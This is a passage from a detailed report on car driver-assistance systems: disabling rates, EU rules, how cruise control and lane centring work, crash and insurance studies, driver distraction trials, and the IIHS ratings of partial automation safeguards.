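The best measurements of whether drivers leave these systems on come from American car dealerships, where IIHS researchers checked the settings of cars brought in for service. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (2018), Reagan and colleagues found front crash prevention on in 93% of cars and lane systems on in 51%. In an earlier IIHS check of Hondas that beeped to warn of lane drift, the warning was on in about a third of cars. Many drivers therefore left crash prevention on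 but turned lane systems off, probably because lane warnings are far more frequent and usually concern a drift that the driver has already noticed or intended.

Those rates don't apply directly to Europe, because the General Safety Regulation requires AEB, lane keeping and speed assistance to come back on every time the driver starts the car. Someone who dislikes a system and makes three trips a day has to switch it off more than a thousand times a year.

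The law also makes some systems harder to disable than others:

- AEB and lane keeping have no shared off switch. The driver must disable each separately, and lane keeping takes at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing and holding a button.
- The sound of a lane warning must be easy to silence without disabling the steering correction.
- The driver may turn speed assistance off completely, or keep the limit on display and turn off only the warning. The rules set no minimum number of actions.
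- The driver cannot turn off the event data recorder, which stores what the car and its safety systems did around the time of a crash.

Letting drivers silence the lane-assistance sound without turning off the steering is sensible, because the PARTS results suggest that the steering provides most of the benefit. But when speed assistance relies on a sound, a driver who silences it is left with only a flashing symbol.

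ETSC, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objected to the audible option before the Commission adopted it. Its letter to ministers cited research by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, which predicted that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off such a system. The carmakers had an interest in how the rules turned out. ETSC also cited a University of Leeds study that found audible alerts the most annoying. ETSC preferred feedback through the accelerator pedal or a limit on engine power.

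A less forceful warning can reduce speeding more than a forceful one if more drivers leave it on. For example, if a forceful warning cuts speeding by 40% when it is on but half of drivers disable it, the overall cut is 20%. A milder warning that cuts speeding by 25% but stays on in nine cars out of ten would achieve an overall cut of 22.5%.

The Commission answered that not every vehicle can use every kind of feedback, so carmakers needed a choice. It also argued that nobody could compare the options properly until many cars had them. The argument is reasonable, but the choice allowed carmakers to use the sound, probably the cheapest option, before anyone knew whether drivers would put up with it.

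In a British survey of more than 2,000 drivers by the road-safety charity Brake, 67% wanted speed assistance to be mandatory and 68% wanted mandatory AEB. Brake ran the survey with Seeing Machines, a company that makes driver-monitoring systems. Drivers can favour a safety system in principle and still turn it off when it misreads a sign. Thatcham Research says that drivers do this, but its tests measured only the systems' accuracy.

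More accurate speed-limit detection would reduce the conflict between safety and annoyance, and crash-test ratings may improve accuracy sooner than the law does. Euro NCAP (2024) published a draft protocol that awarded points to systems that showed the correct limit for more than 80% of the distance driven and at more than 80% of changes of limit. The worst car in Thatcham's tests would fail the second requirement. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Euro NCAP is introducing road tests of around 1,200 miles per car in at least three countries.

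Europe should also have much better data on whether drivers switch these systems off than the dealership checks provide. The 2021 rules require carmakers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with speed assistance on and off, separately for each kind of feedback. National authorities had to pass the combined figures to the Commission every six months for two years from July 2024. The figures would show whether drivers really turn off audible warnings and leave pedal feedback on, but they do not appear to be public yet. By July 7, 2027, the Commission must report on whether the required systems work as intended, including how often speed assistance is wrong on real roads, and it may then propose changes to the law.

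## Cruise control with lane centring: the BMW and Nissan comparison

The European Union requires lane departure prevention but not lane centring or adaptive cruise control. Carmakers usually sell these two together as partial automation, and more than half of new model lines offered the combination in 2023, as Cicchino notes in *Convenience or safety system?* (2024). A car that is already managing its speed and position when a hazard develops could in theory avoid crashes that a last-second intervention can't. Any such benefit is much harder to measure than that of AEB, mainly because drivers decide when to switch the system on.

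### How adaptive cruise control keeps its distance

Behind a slower vehicle, adaptive cruise control aims for a gap that grows with speed:

desired gap = fixed distance + time gap × speed

With a fixed distance of 5 metres and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) has a target following distance of 5 + 1.5 × 30 = 50 metres. At a standstill, the target is 5 metres. Drivers can usually choose between several time gaps.

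A simple controller works out the acceleration from the error in the gap and the difference in speed:

acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − desired gap) + 0.5 × (speed of vehicle ahead − own speed)

Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second. The two multipliers are invented. In real cars, engineers tune these values for comfort as well as safety. The table shows what this controller does at 30 metres per second.

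| Gap | Speed of vehicle ahead | Effect of gap error | Effect of speed difference | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 30 m/s | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 60 m | 28 m/s | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 40 m | 30 m/s | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 40 m | 31 m/s | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

In the second row the car slows down even though it is 10 metres further back than it needs to be, because it is closing on the vehicle ahead. In the last row a slightly faster car has just cut in. The gap is too short but already growing, so the car does not need to brake. A controller that used only the gap would speed up until the gap shrank to 50 metres, arrive there too fast, brake, and repeat the cycle.

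Designers also limit how hard cruise control can brake. If the limit is 3.5 metres per second squared, about a third of what the brakes can do on a dry road, the car needs 129 metres to stop from 67 mph. If the sensors first confirm a stationary queue at 100 metres, cruise control cannot stop the car in time even if it responds at once, so AEB or the driver has to brake harder.

### How lane centring steers

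Lane centring uses the same camera view of the lane markings as lane departure prevention. The software estimates the car's sideways distance from the middle of the lane (the lateral offset), the angle between the car and the lane (the heading error), and how sharply the road ahead bends (the curvature). A simple controller adds up a contribution from each:

steering-wheel angle = angle for the bend + 1° per metre of offset + 1.5° per degree of heading error

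To follow the bend, the front wheels must turn by an angle of roughly the car's wheelbase divided by the bend's radius. A wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a radius of 500 metres give 0.0054 radians, or 0.31 degrees. If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the road wheels, it must turn 4.6 degrees, and slightly more in practice because tyres slip sideways. If the road bends left and the car is 0.3 metres too far to the right and pointing half a degree too far right, the system turns the steering wheel left by 4.6 degrees for the bend, 0.3 for the car's position and 0.75 for its heading, or about 5.7 degrees in total.

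All three terms are necessary. Without the curvature term, this controller would not turn the wheel far enough for the bend until the car was 4.6 metres off-centre, which is outside the lane. Without the heading term, the car would weave. It would reach the middle of the lane still angled across it, so it would cross to the other side and come back, with each full swing taking about ten seconds at 67 mph.

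The steering has a limit too, partly so that the driver can overpower a mistake. If designers cap the sideways acceleration at 2 metres per second squared, the tightest bend the car can follow at 67 mph has a radius of 450 metres (v²/a). *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) sorts failures on real roads into errors of perception, planning and control. It also models how speed, curvature and steering limits are related, partly to help engineers design bends and set speed limits that such systems can handle.

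Drivers often interrupt both controllers. On the 2018 Nissan Rogue, a small SUV, the steering assistance pauses when the driver signals, turns the wheel or presses the accelerator. Pressing the brake cancels both steering assistance and cruise control. The steering assistance also switches off when the windscreen wipers run at low or high speed, so it is unavailable in steady rain.

### Which cars, crashes and roads

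Cicchino studied two early systems, both of which required the driver's hands on the wheel. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was an option on the 2018 and 2019 Rogue. BMW's Driving Assistant Plus was an option on many BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017, including the 3 and 5 Series and the X5. The carmakers supplied lists showing how each car was equipped.

Cicchino matched the cars to police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and counted only the kinds that partial automation might prevent. These were rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the one in front, and lane departures. A crash counted as a lane departure if the car left the road or sideswiped a vehicle going the same way, unless the car was changing lanes, merging or turning. The main analysis covered only interstates, freeways and other expressways (motorways, for short), where drivers use these systems most.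 Mileage came from odometer readings, and the analysis controlled for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

Every car with partial automation also had lane departure prevention, and the Rogues among them also had AEB. Comparing these cars with unequipped ones would therefore attribute to the continuous system crashes that the brief interventions prevented. On motorways, Rogues with AEB alone had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues without it, similar to the PARTS estimate. The table therefore shows how much lower the crash rate was with partial automation than with the corresponding brief intervention alone, with 95% confidence intervals.

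| Crashes | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | 26% lower (0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Rogue, lane departure | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |
| BMW and Mini, lane departure | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

Rogues with adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had 10% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than those with AEB alone, but the interval ranged from 31% fewer to 18% more.

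Cicchino did not analyse rear-end crashes for BMW. BMW buyers who chose adaptive cruise control also got better AEB, which combined a camera with radar. On cars without adaptive cruise control, AEB used only radar, and on some models it worked only up to 35 mph. Any difference in rear-end crashes could have come from the better AEB.

### Why the Nissan result is doubtful

For the Rogue, the reduction in crashes on motorways is sizeable and at the edge of statistical significance, but the reductions on slow roads are at least as large. ProPILOT should have had little effect there, because its lane centring works below 37 mph only when the car is following another vehicle, and drivers seldom use such systems on local streets. If the system were preventing the crashes, the benefit should be concentrated on motorways. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least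 part of the reduction.

For a rough estimate, suppose the slow-road result captures every difference between the two groups except the system itself. Rogues with ProPILOT had 0.74 times the other group's rear-end crash rate on motorways and 0.57 times its rate on slow roads. Dividing 0.74 by 0.57 gives 1.3, so under this assumption they had 30% more rear-end crashes on motorways than expected from their slow-road record. The uncertainty is too large to conclude that the system caused harm. If the two estimates are independent, the interval runs from about 17% fewer crashes to twice as many.

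Headlights are one possible explanation. Depending on the package, Rogues of these years had headlights that IIHS rated either "poor" or "acceptable", the second-highest grade. IIHS (2024) reports that cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. In the dark, their lane departure rate on motorways was 43% lower than that of cars with lane departure prevention alone, a larger difference than in daylight. Better headlights cannot easily explain all of that difference, because in other IIHS research "acceptable" headlights reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15% compared with "poor" ones. The people who paid for ProPILOT may also have been more careful drivers. In addition, drivers of the Rogue had to switch lane departure prevention on for every trip, and many presumably didn't, which put the comparison cars at a disadvantage.

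The slow-road check also has a weakness, and correcting for it could make ProPILOT look more effective. Odometers do not record which roads a car used, so the study divided crashes on each kind of road by the car's total mileage. Suppose people bought ProPILOT because they drive on motorways a lot, so that motorways make up 36% of their mileage instead of 30%, and slow roads 24% instead of 30%. Even with identical driving and equipment, they would appear to have 20% more motorway crashes per mile and 20% fewer on slow roads. Correcting for this would turn the 26% reduction on motorways into 38%, and the 43% reduction on slow roads into 29%. The larger reduction would then be on motorways, which could reflect a real benefit from ProPILOT. Nobody knows whether these owners' mileage differed in this way, so the Rogue figures cannot settle whether ProPILOT reduces crashes.

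The BMW result is imprecise because only 72 lane departure crashes on motorways involved cars with Driving Assistant Plus. A study would need roughly 700 such crashes among the equipped cars to reliably detect a true reduction of 10%, even with an unlimited number of comparison cars.

### The insurance claims

Insurance data cover more events in less detail. HLDI had studied the same two makes in 2021, using claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property, such as when a driver hits the car in front. For the Rogue, warning and AEB together reduced these claims by 8%. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT reduced them further.

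The BMW figures come from HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021). Each row of the table compares cars that had the listed equipment with cars that had none of it.

| Equipment | Fewer property damage claims | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and AEB | 12.8% | 9.6% to 15.8% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 24.7% | 13.0% to 34.8% |
| The same, plus lane centring and front cross-traffic alert | 25.0% | 21.0% to 28.8% |

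The benefit appears to double with adaptive cruise control, and lane centring appears to add nothing further. Some or all of the doubling may come from better AEB, which these cars also got when the buyer chose cruise control. The estimate for cruise control without lane centring also has a wide interval. An earlier edition of the study had only about 30,000 insured vehicle years of data for that group, against about 120,000 for Driving Assistant Plus, according to Insurance-Canada.ca (2020).

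The finding about lane centring is more informative but still limited. Claims do not show where a crash happened or whether the system was on. Many are for scrapes in car parks, which lane centring could not affect, so a benefit confined to motorways would be hard to see. Claims of this type also leave out many of the crashes that lane centring is most likely to prevent, because a driver who runs off the road alone may damage only their own car.

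### Why continuous control might add little

IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Cicchino said more cautiously that there is no convincing evidence that it prevents crashes, and that people should regard it as a convenience until there is. The evidence supports Cicchino's statement better than Harkey's, because the estimates are so uncertain that they are compatible with a useful benefit or with some harm.

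However, there are good reasons to expect a small effect. AEB already halves the rear-end crashes that adaptive cruise control might prevent, and partial automation relies on similar sensors, so it may miss many of the same hazards. But partial automation acts earlier, so it might keep a dangerous situation from developing.

The type of road also limits how many crashes partial automation can prevent. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had only 10% of the crashes, since they have no pedestrians or junctions with crossing traffic. Cicchino reports that only 6% of police-reported crashes were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving, and it prevented every such crash while it was on, it would prevent about 3% of all crashes, including many that AEB would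 have prevented anyway. The share of deaths prevented could be higher, because interstate crashes happen at high speed.

### Following distance and the Super Cruise studies

The best argument on the other side is that adaptive cruise control changes how people drive before anything goes wrong. In simulators and field tests, drivers using it kept longer gaps, tailgated less and changed lanes less often. When two cars at the same speed brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop, so the follower avoids a crash if its gap is longer than the distance it covers before its brakes take effect. At 67 mph, a 50-metre gap allows a delay of 1.7 seconds and a 25-metre gap allows 0.8 seconds, a difference that a distracted driver could easily need.

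The largest field evidence comes from General Motors' Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped roads and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 months of driving in 2,642 Cadillac CT6 saloons with the system and 1,196 without it. The cars transmitted their positions, the system's status and any hard braking (deceleration above 2.6 m/s², or about 0.27 g). Five of the seven authors worked at the University of Michigan and two at General Motors, and NHTSA partly funded the study.

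The researchers compared driving with Super Cruise on and off, on the same stretches of road and at a similar time of day. The odds of hard braking were 42% lower with Super Cruise on. In CT6s without Super Cruise, adaptive cruise control alone lowered the odds by 40% compared with manual driving. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the driving in the Super Cruise comparison also used adaptive cruise control. Still, they suggest that most of the benefit comes from speed control rather than steering.

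LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, repeated the analysis with 5,829 cars from model year 2021. Hard braking was 37% less frequent in typical conditions for the system, with traffic flowing freely about 90% of the time, and 22% less frequent where traffic flowed freely only half the time. Drivers also changed lanes 54% to 75% less often, which should reduce opportunities for sideswipes.

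How much safety this represents depends on how well hard braking indicates crash risk. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) tests this by comparing hard-braking events on stretches of road with crash records from California and Virginia. An indicator that works for roads may not work for driving systems, because a controller that drives smoothly but fails to detect a stopped car would hit it without braking hard.

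The method may also understate hard braking with Super Cruise. A driver who sees trouble ahead and presses the brake switches the system off, so some of the hardest braking may fall just outside the stretches counted as Super Cruise driving. LeBlanc and colleagues looked separately at the five seconds after the system disengaged. When it had asked the driver to take over and the car was not near a motorway exit, hard braking was 2.2 times as common as the amount of mild braking would predict. The data did not show whether the driver or the car was braking, so the cause is unknown.

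Neither study recorded a crash serious enough to trigger the car's automatic call for help while Super Cruise was on. But the two fleets covered only about 4.5 million miles with it on, so the true rate could still be as high as one such crash per 1.5 million miles. In the first study, the CT6s without Super Cruise had no such crashes on the same roads either. Leslie and colleagues, cited by Cicchino, separately compared police-reported motorway crashes and found no meaningful difference between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

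### Fitted is not the same as engaged

All of these crash and claims studies compare cars that have partial automation with cars that don't, whether or not the system was on. The difference between having a system and using it hardly matters for AEB, because more than nine in ten drivers leave it on, but it may matter more than anything else for partial automation.

In the first Super Cruise study, 28% of the cars with the system were never driven with it on. Across the fleet, it was on for 18% of the distance driven on motorways, and half of all uses lasted less than 2.6 minutes. Among cars in which it was used, 14% had it on for more than half of their motorway distance. Use varied even more between drivers in a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, from 0.2% to 65% of their motorway miles.

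As with lane departure prevention, low use dilutes any effect:

reduction per fitted car = share of crash risk met with the system on × reduction while it is on

If a system prevents 40% of relevant crashes while it is on, but drivers use it for only 18% of their exposure to those crashes, cars that have it will have about 7% fewer of them. The BMW study could not have distinguished that reduction from zero. Nor could it have detected the increase of about 7% from a system that made such crashes 40% more likely while in use. The absence of a clear effect is therefore weak evidence against the concern that these systems encourage drivers to stop paying attention.

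Comparing crash rates with the system on and off would remove the dilution but introduce a different bias, because drivers choose easy conditions for using the system. Super Cruise users switched it on more at night, outside cities, in dry weather, on straighter roads and, above all, in free-flowing traffic. A low crash rate in such conditions may be due more to the conditions than to the system, a problem that also affects the crash rates Tesla publishes. A convincing study would need far more than 4.5 million miles of driving, a record of whether the system was on just before each crash, and a comparison with manual driving on the same roads in similar traffic.

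### Newer systems

The cars in the BMW and Nissan studies are now seven to thirteen years old, and their systems were early designs. BMW still uses the old name, and BMW Canada's *Driving Assistant Plus* (2026) describes a current package of cameras and radar that maintains the car's speed, lane position and distance from the vehicle ahead. The crash record of a 2015 model is weak evidence of how safe the current package is.

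As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Cicchino's comparison with newer cars. The closest follow-up is an HLDI study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, reported in IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). Claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower with AEB alone and 39% lower with the largest bundle of features. That bundle included adaptive cruise control but no lane centring, so the study does not test partial automation. Much of the extra benefit probably came from better AEB and from automatic braking in reverse, which prevents collisions in car parks.

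There is even less research on injuries. According to *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026), Ding and colleagues modelled injury severity in crashes of Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles, but did not compare them with vehicles that had neither. The Michigan group has scheduled a third Super Cruise field study, of 10,000 cars from model year 2025. It will include undivided roads, where the system has to deal with oncoming traffic.

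## How drivers behave when the car steers itself

Crash records rarely show whether partial automation was on, or what the driver was doing in the minutes before the crash. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) therefore lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras for a month at a time. Many drivers became more distracted as they got used to the automation, but the samples were small and the groups differed a good deal.

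### Why supervising is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens, according to experiments Bainbridge cited. Operators also lose skills they seldom practise, and then have to take over when the situation is unusually difficult.

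Drivers can become worse at supervising a system as it gets more reliable. Suppose someone drives 50 miles a day with the system on. If it makes a serious mistake every 100 miles, they must correct it every other day, so they have good reason to keep watching. If it makes one every 10,000 miles, they go more than six months between mistakes and may stop expecting any. The more reliable system is still safer overall unless the driver becomes a hundred times more likely to miss each mistake.

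Supervision can fail in several ways, which call for different remedies. The table illustrates them with a stopped car ahead that the system has not detected.

| Problem | What the driver does | Would a camera watching the eyes help? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling vigilance | Looks at the road but notices the stopped car late | Only if the driver shows signs of drowsiness |
| Overreliance | Sees the stopped car and waits for the system to brake | Only if trust also leads the driver to look away |
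| Mode confusion | Waits for a system that has already switched off | No; the driver needs a clearer signal |
| Loss of awareness of the road | Looks up from a phone and has to work out what is happening | Yes, by shortening the time spent looking away |

A driver who trusts the system too much may pick up a phone and lose track of the traffic. Mueller reports that regular users of partial automation often have a false sense of security about what it can do.

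Mode confusion depends more on the car's design. The Nissan Rogue's steering assistance, for example, switches off when the wipers run, and a driver may not notice. In IIHS tests, Volvo's Pilot Assist switched off without an alert when the driver unbuckled the seat belt.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* examines where drivers looked around 290 occasions when they chose to switch Autopilot off on motorways. InsideEVs reported that they looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, and that fewer of their glances had to do with driving. None of these occasions was an emergency, so the data do not show how quickly the drivers would have reacted to one.

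Not all research finds that attention falls. McDonnell and colleagues, cited in the Volvo study described below, retested drivers after six weeks with partial automation and found that their mental workload was higher with the system on than when they drove manually. Workload with the system on had fallen since their first drive only on an undemanding motorway.

### How a car monitors its driver

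The simplest monitor measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. It is cheap, but a hand resting on the wheel may produce almost no torque on a straight road. Some cars instead have a capacitive sensor in the rim, which detects a hand's touch electrically. Neither type shows where the driver is looking.

A camera can estimate where the driver is looking. It usually sits on the steering column or near the instrument panel and uses infrared light, so it works in the dark without dazzling the driver. Software finds the face and estimates the head's direction from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. It can estimate the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil relative to the light's reflection on the eye. If sunglasses hide the eyes, the software may have to rely on the head's direction alone. The distraction warnings that EU law requires can use the same kind of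 camera.

Drivers need to glance at mirrors and the dashboard, so the car waits for a set time after the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel before giving a warning. It typically shows a message first, then adds a sound, and then a vibration or a tug on the brakes. Starting gently limits annoyance and the risk that a startled driver will swerve. If the driver still does not respond, some cars slow down while staying in their lane. Some also lock the driver out of the system until the next trip.

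Drivers can defeat every kind of monitor, and some do so deliberately. Even without tampering, a monitor measures only the position of the hands, head or eyes, which is indirect evidence of attention.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 Boston-area drivers who borrowed one of two 2017 Volvo S90 saloons between 2016 and 2019. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, each person used the car as their own for four weeks. Analysts coded video from 8,620 miles on motorways, noting when drivers used a phone, adjusted the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or handled objects.

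Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the trial. The first update kept lane centring on more continuously, and the second made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. Reagan and colleagues therefore divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the percentage of driving time each group spent on those distracting activities.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
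|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: before both updates | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B: between the updates | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C: after both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

Groups A and B were cautious with Pilot Assist at first, but then their distraction more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Groups A and B were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it only in the second half of the month, although IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with it. Over all four weeks, weighted by hours, group A was distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and group B about 11% and 12%.

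Some of these figures are based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of only 0.6 hours, or about 36 minutes, in weeks 3 and 4. A quarter of that is nine minutes, and drivers spent nearly all of it on things like eating and grooming, so a single driver's meal could account for much of the result.

Group C has far more data, but it differs from the other groups in too many ways to attribute its results to the software. The researchers recruited these nine people because they drove a lot on motorways, and their training emphasised the system's benefits more than its limits. In the first half of the month, they were clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but in the second half the difference was not statistically significant.

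In weeks 3 and 4, all three groups were less distracted with adaptive cruise control alone (10%, 16% and 18%) than with Pilot Assist. This suggests that automating the steering adds to distraction, although drivers chose when to use each system and may have saved Pilot Assist for easier stretches.

In weeks 3 and 4 of the trial, group A's odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 88. IIHS published an early version of this finding in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) and later corrected it after discovering errors in the video coding. Group A almost certainly took their hands off more with Pilot Assist, but the size of the increase among drivers in general is unknown.

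### A month with Tesla's Autopilot

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people respond to the alerts. Fourteen drivers, twelve of them men, borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and drove a total of 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. None had used partial automation before. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot relied on steering torque to monitor drivers at the time.

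The first alert was silent. A message and a flashing blue light on the central screen asked the driver to turn the wheel slightly. After up to about 15 seconds the car added a beep, then two beeps, and finally a continuous tone while it slowed down and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. (Tesla's recall of December 2023 came after the study.)

The drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles, and 98% of them ended at the silent stage. The table gives the number of lockouts and the estimated rates per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on.

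| Week | Silent alerts only | Escalated alerts | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers apparently learned how long they could ignore the car before it beeped. In the seconds around the silent alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between weeks 1 and 4. Glances away from the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did activities unrelated to driving. After an alert ended, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner.

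Whether this pattern is safer depends on how long each lapse lasts. Suppose a driver can respond in time only if they look up within two seconds after a hazard appears. The first 18 seconds of a 20-second lapse are then dangerous, because the driver would look up too late for a hazard that appeared during them. Ten 4-second lapses add up to twice as much inattention, but only 20 of those 40 seconds are dangerous, so the risk is nearly the same. Ten 3-second lapses would include only 10 dangerous seconds, so the risk would be much lower. The study did not measure inattention over whole trips, so it cannot show whether the risk rose or fell.

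Torque sensors can miss a driver's hand on the wheel. In 52% of the silent alerts with clear enough video, the driver already had a hand there. Drivers looked at the road 56% of the time during these alerts, down from 77% just before, mostly because they looked at the screen. The alerts therefore drew some attentive drivers' eyes off the road, although they were meant to restore attention.

When both hands were off the wheel, drivers took 2.6 seconds on average to put one back, and they got no faster over the month. A car at 67 mph travels nearly 80 metres in that time. Drivers were responding to an icon rather than a hazard, so they might react faster in an emergency. But a driver with a hand back on the wheel may still not know what is happening on the road. Schwarz and colleagues, cited by Reagan and colleagues, found that drivers who took up other tasks while using partial automation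 did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though they had been told to watch for one.

One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds, so they may not have understood the message. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the alerts began. A lockout therefore does not prove that the driver had let go, but it does mean they failed to satisfy the sensor through a long series of alarms.

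A study of 14 people can show that such behaviour happens and how it can develop, but not how common it is. Four of the 14 had at least one lockout. Even if the 14 were a random sample of new users, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. The volunteers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car and knew it was recording them. Neither study followed drivers for long enough to measure crashes.

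### The IIHS safeguard ratings

In March 2024, IIHS began rating how well partial automation keeps drivers involved, using the criteria in *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024). To earn a "good" grade for attention reminders, a system must give two kinds of alert, such as a message and a sound, within 10 seconds of the driver becoming disengaged. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind or begin to slow the car. A "good" grade for emergency procedures requires the system to start slowing the car within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation.

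These limits are fairly generous. At 67 mph a car covers 300 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

The other categories cover how well the system monitors the driver's eyes and hands, whether it changes lanes without the driver's agreement, when cruise control restarts after a stop, and whether lane centring stays on when the driver steers a little. The most weight goes to whether the driver can use the system without a seat belt, or with AEB or lane departure prevention turned off.

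Each weakness adds penalty points. A system with up to 9 points is rated "good", 10 to 29 "acceptable", 30 to 49 "marginal" and 50 or more "poor". Of the first 14 systems rated, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). The table shows eight of them, with totals calculated from the published grades and weights, including those for categories not shown.

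| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | 21 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable | 45 |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Good | 46 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | 50 |
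| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | 73 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | 110 |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Poor | 125 |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 130 |

The overall grades hide large differences. ProPILOT Assist 2.0 missed "marginal" by one point. BlueCruise got 50 of its 73 points for safety features; without those 50, it would have been rated "acceptable". Its driver monitoring was among the best in the group, although the timing of its alerts became an issue in two fatal crashes. A poor rating does not always mean a system is bad at noticing distraction.

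Mercedes-Benz, whose system also rated poor, objected that the test "does not assess the performance of the driver assistance systems" (CleanTechnica, *IIHS Gives Poor Rating To Automated Driving Systems From Tesla*, 2024). That is true, but IIHS designed the test to measure safeguards. A bigger limitation is that IIHS has not yet shown that drivers pay more attention in cars with better ratings.

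IIHS expected rapid improvement, partly because carmakers could fix some faults with software. It does not appear to have rated any more systems since, so its ratings cannot show whether they improved. In September 2025, it announced plans to require driver attention systems for its Top Safety Pick+ award in the coming years (IIHS, 2025). The 2026 award criteria do not include the safeguard ratings, so carmakers can still win the award without improving their safeguards.

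### Can better monitoring make supervision work?

Mueller and colleagues conclude from the Tesla study that if drivers learn a system's rules this quickly, stricter rules could teach them safer habits. The fall in escalated alerts and lockouts supports this, although most of the lockouts came from one person.

The same data suggest that drivers learn to do what the monitor measures and little more. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that. After Volvo strengthened its hands-on-wheel warnings, for example, drivers in group C took both hands off for only about 4 seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds for group A late in the trial, but they were the most distracted group.

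A camera measures something closer to attention than a torque sensor does, so it should work better. Super Cruise uses a camera, and its drivers braked hard less often with the system on, but that comparison doesn't separate the camera's effect from that of the automatic speed control and steering. A proper test, which neither IIHS study ran, would give similar drivers the same car and the same automation, with a torque sensor for half of them and a camera for the rest.

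Even perfect monitoring of drivers' eyes would not prevent overreliance. Mueller cites research in which too much trust kept people from acting on a hazard they could see. In one of these studies, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 106 people supervise a very reliable system on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, and a camera would have classed them as attentive. The share could well be lower on real roads, because people may feel safer on a test track than in traffic.

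## Tesla Autopilot: crashes, recall and verdict

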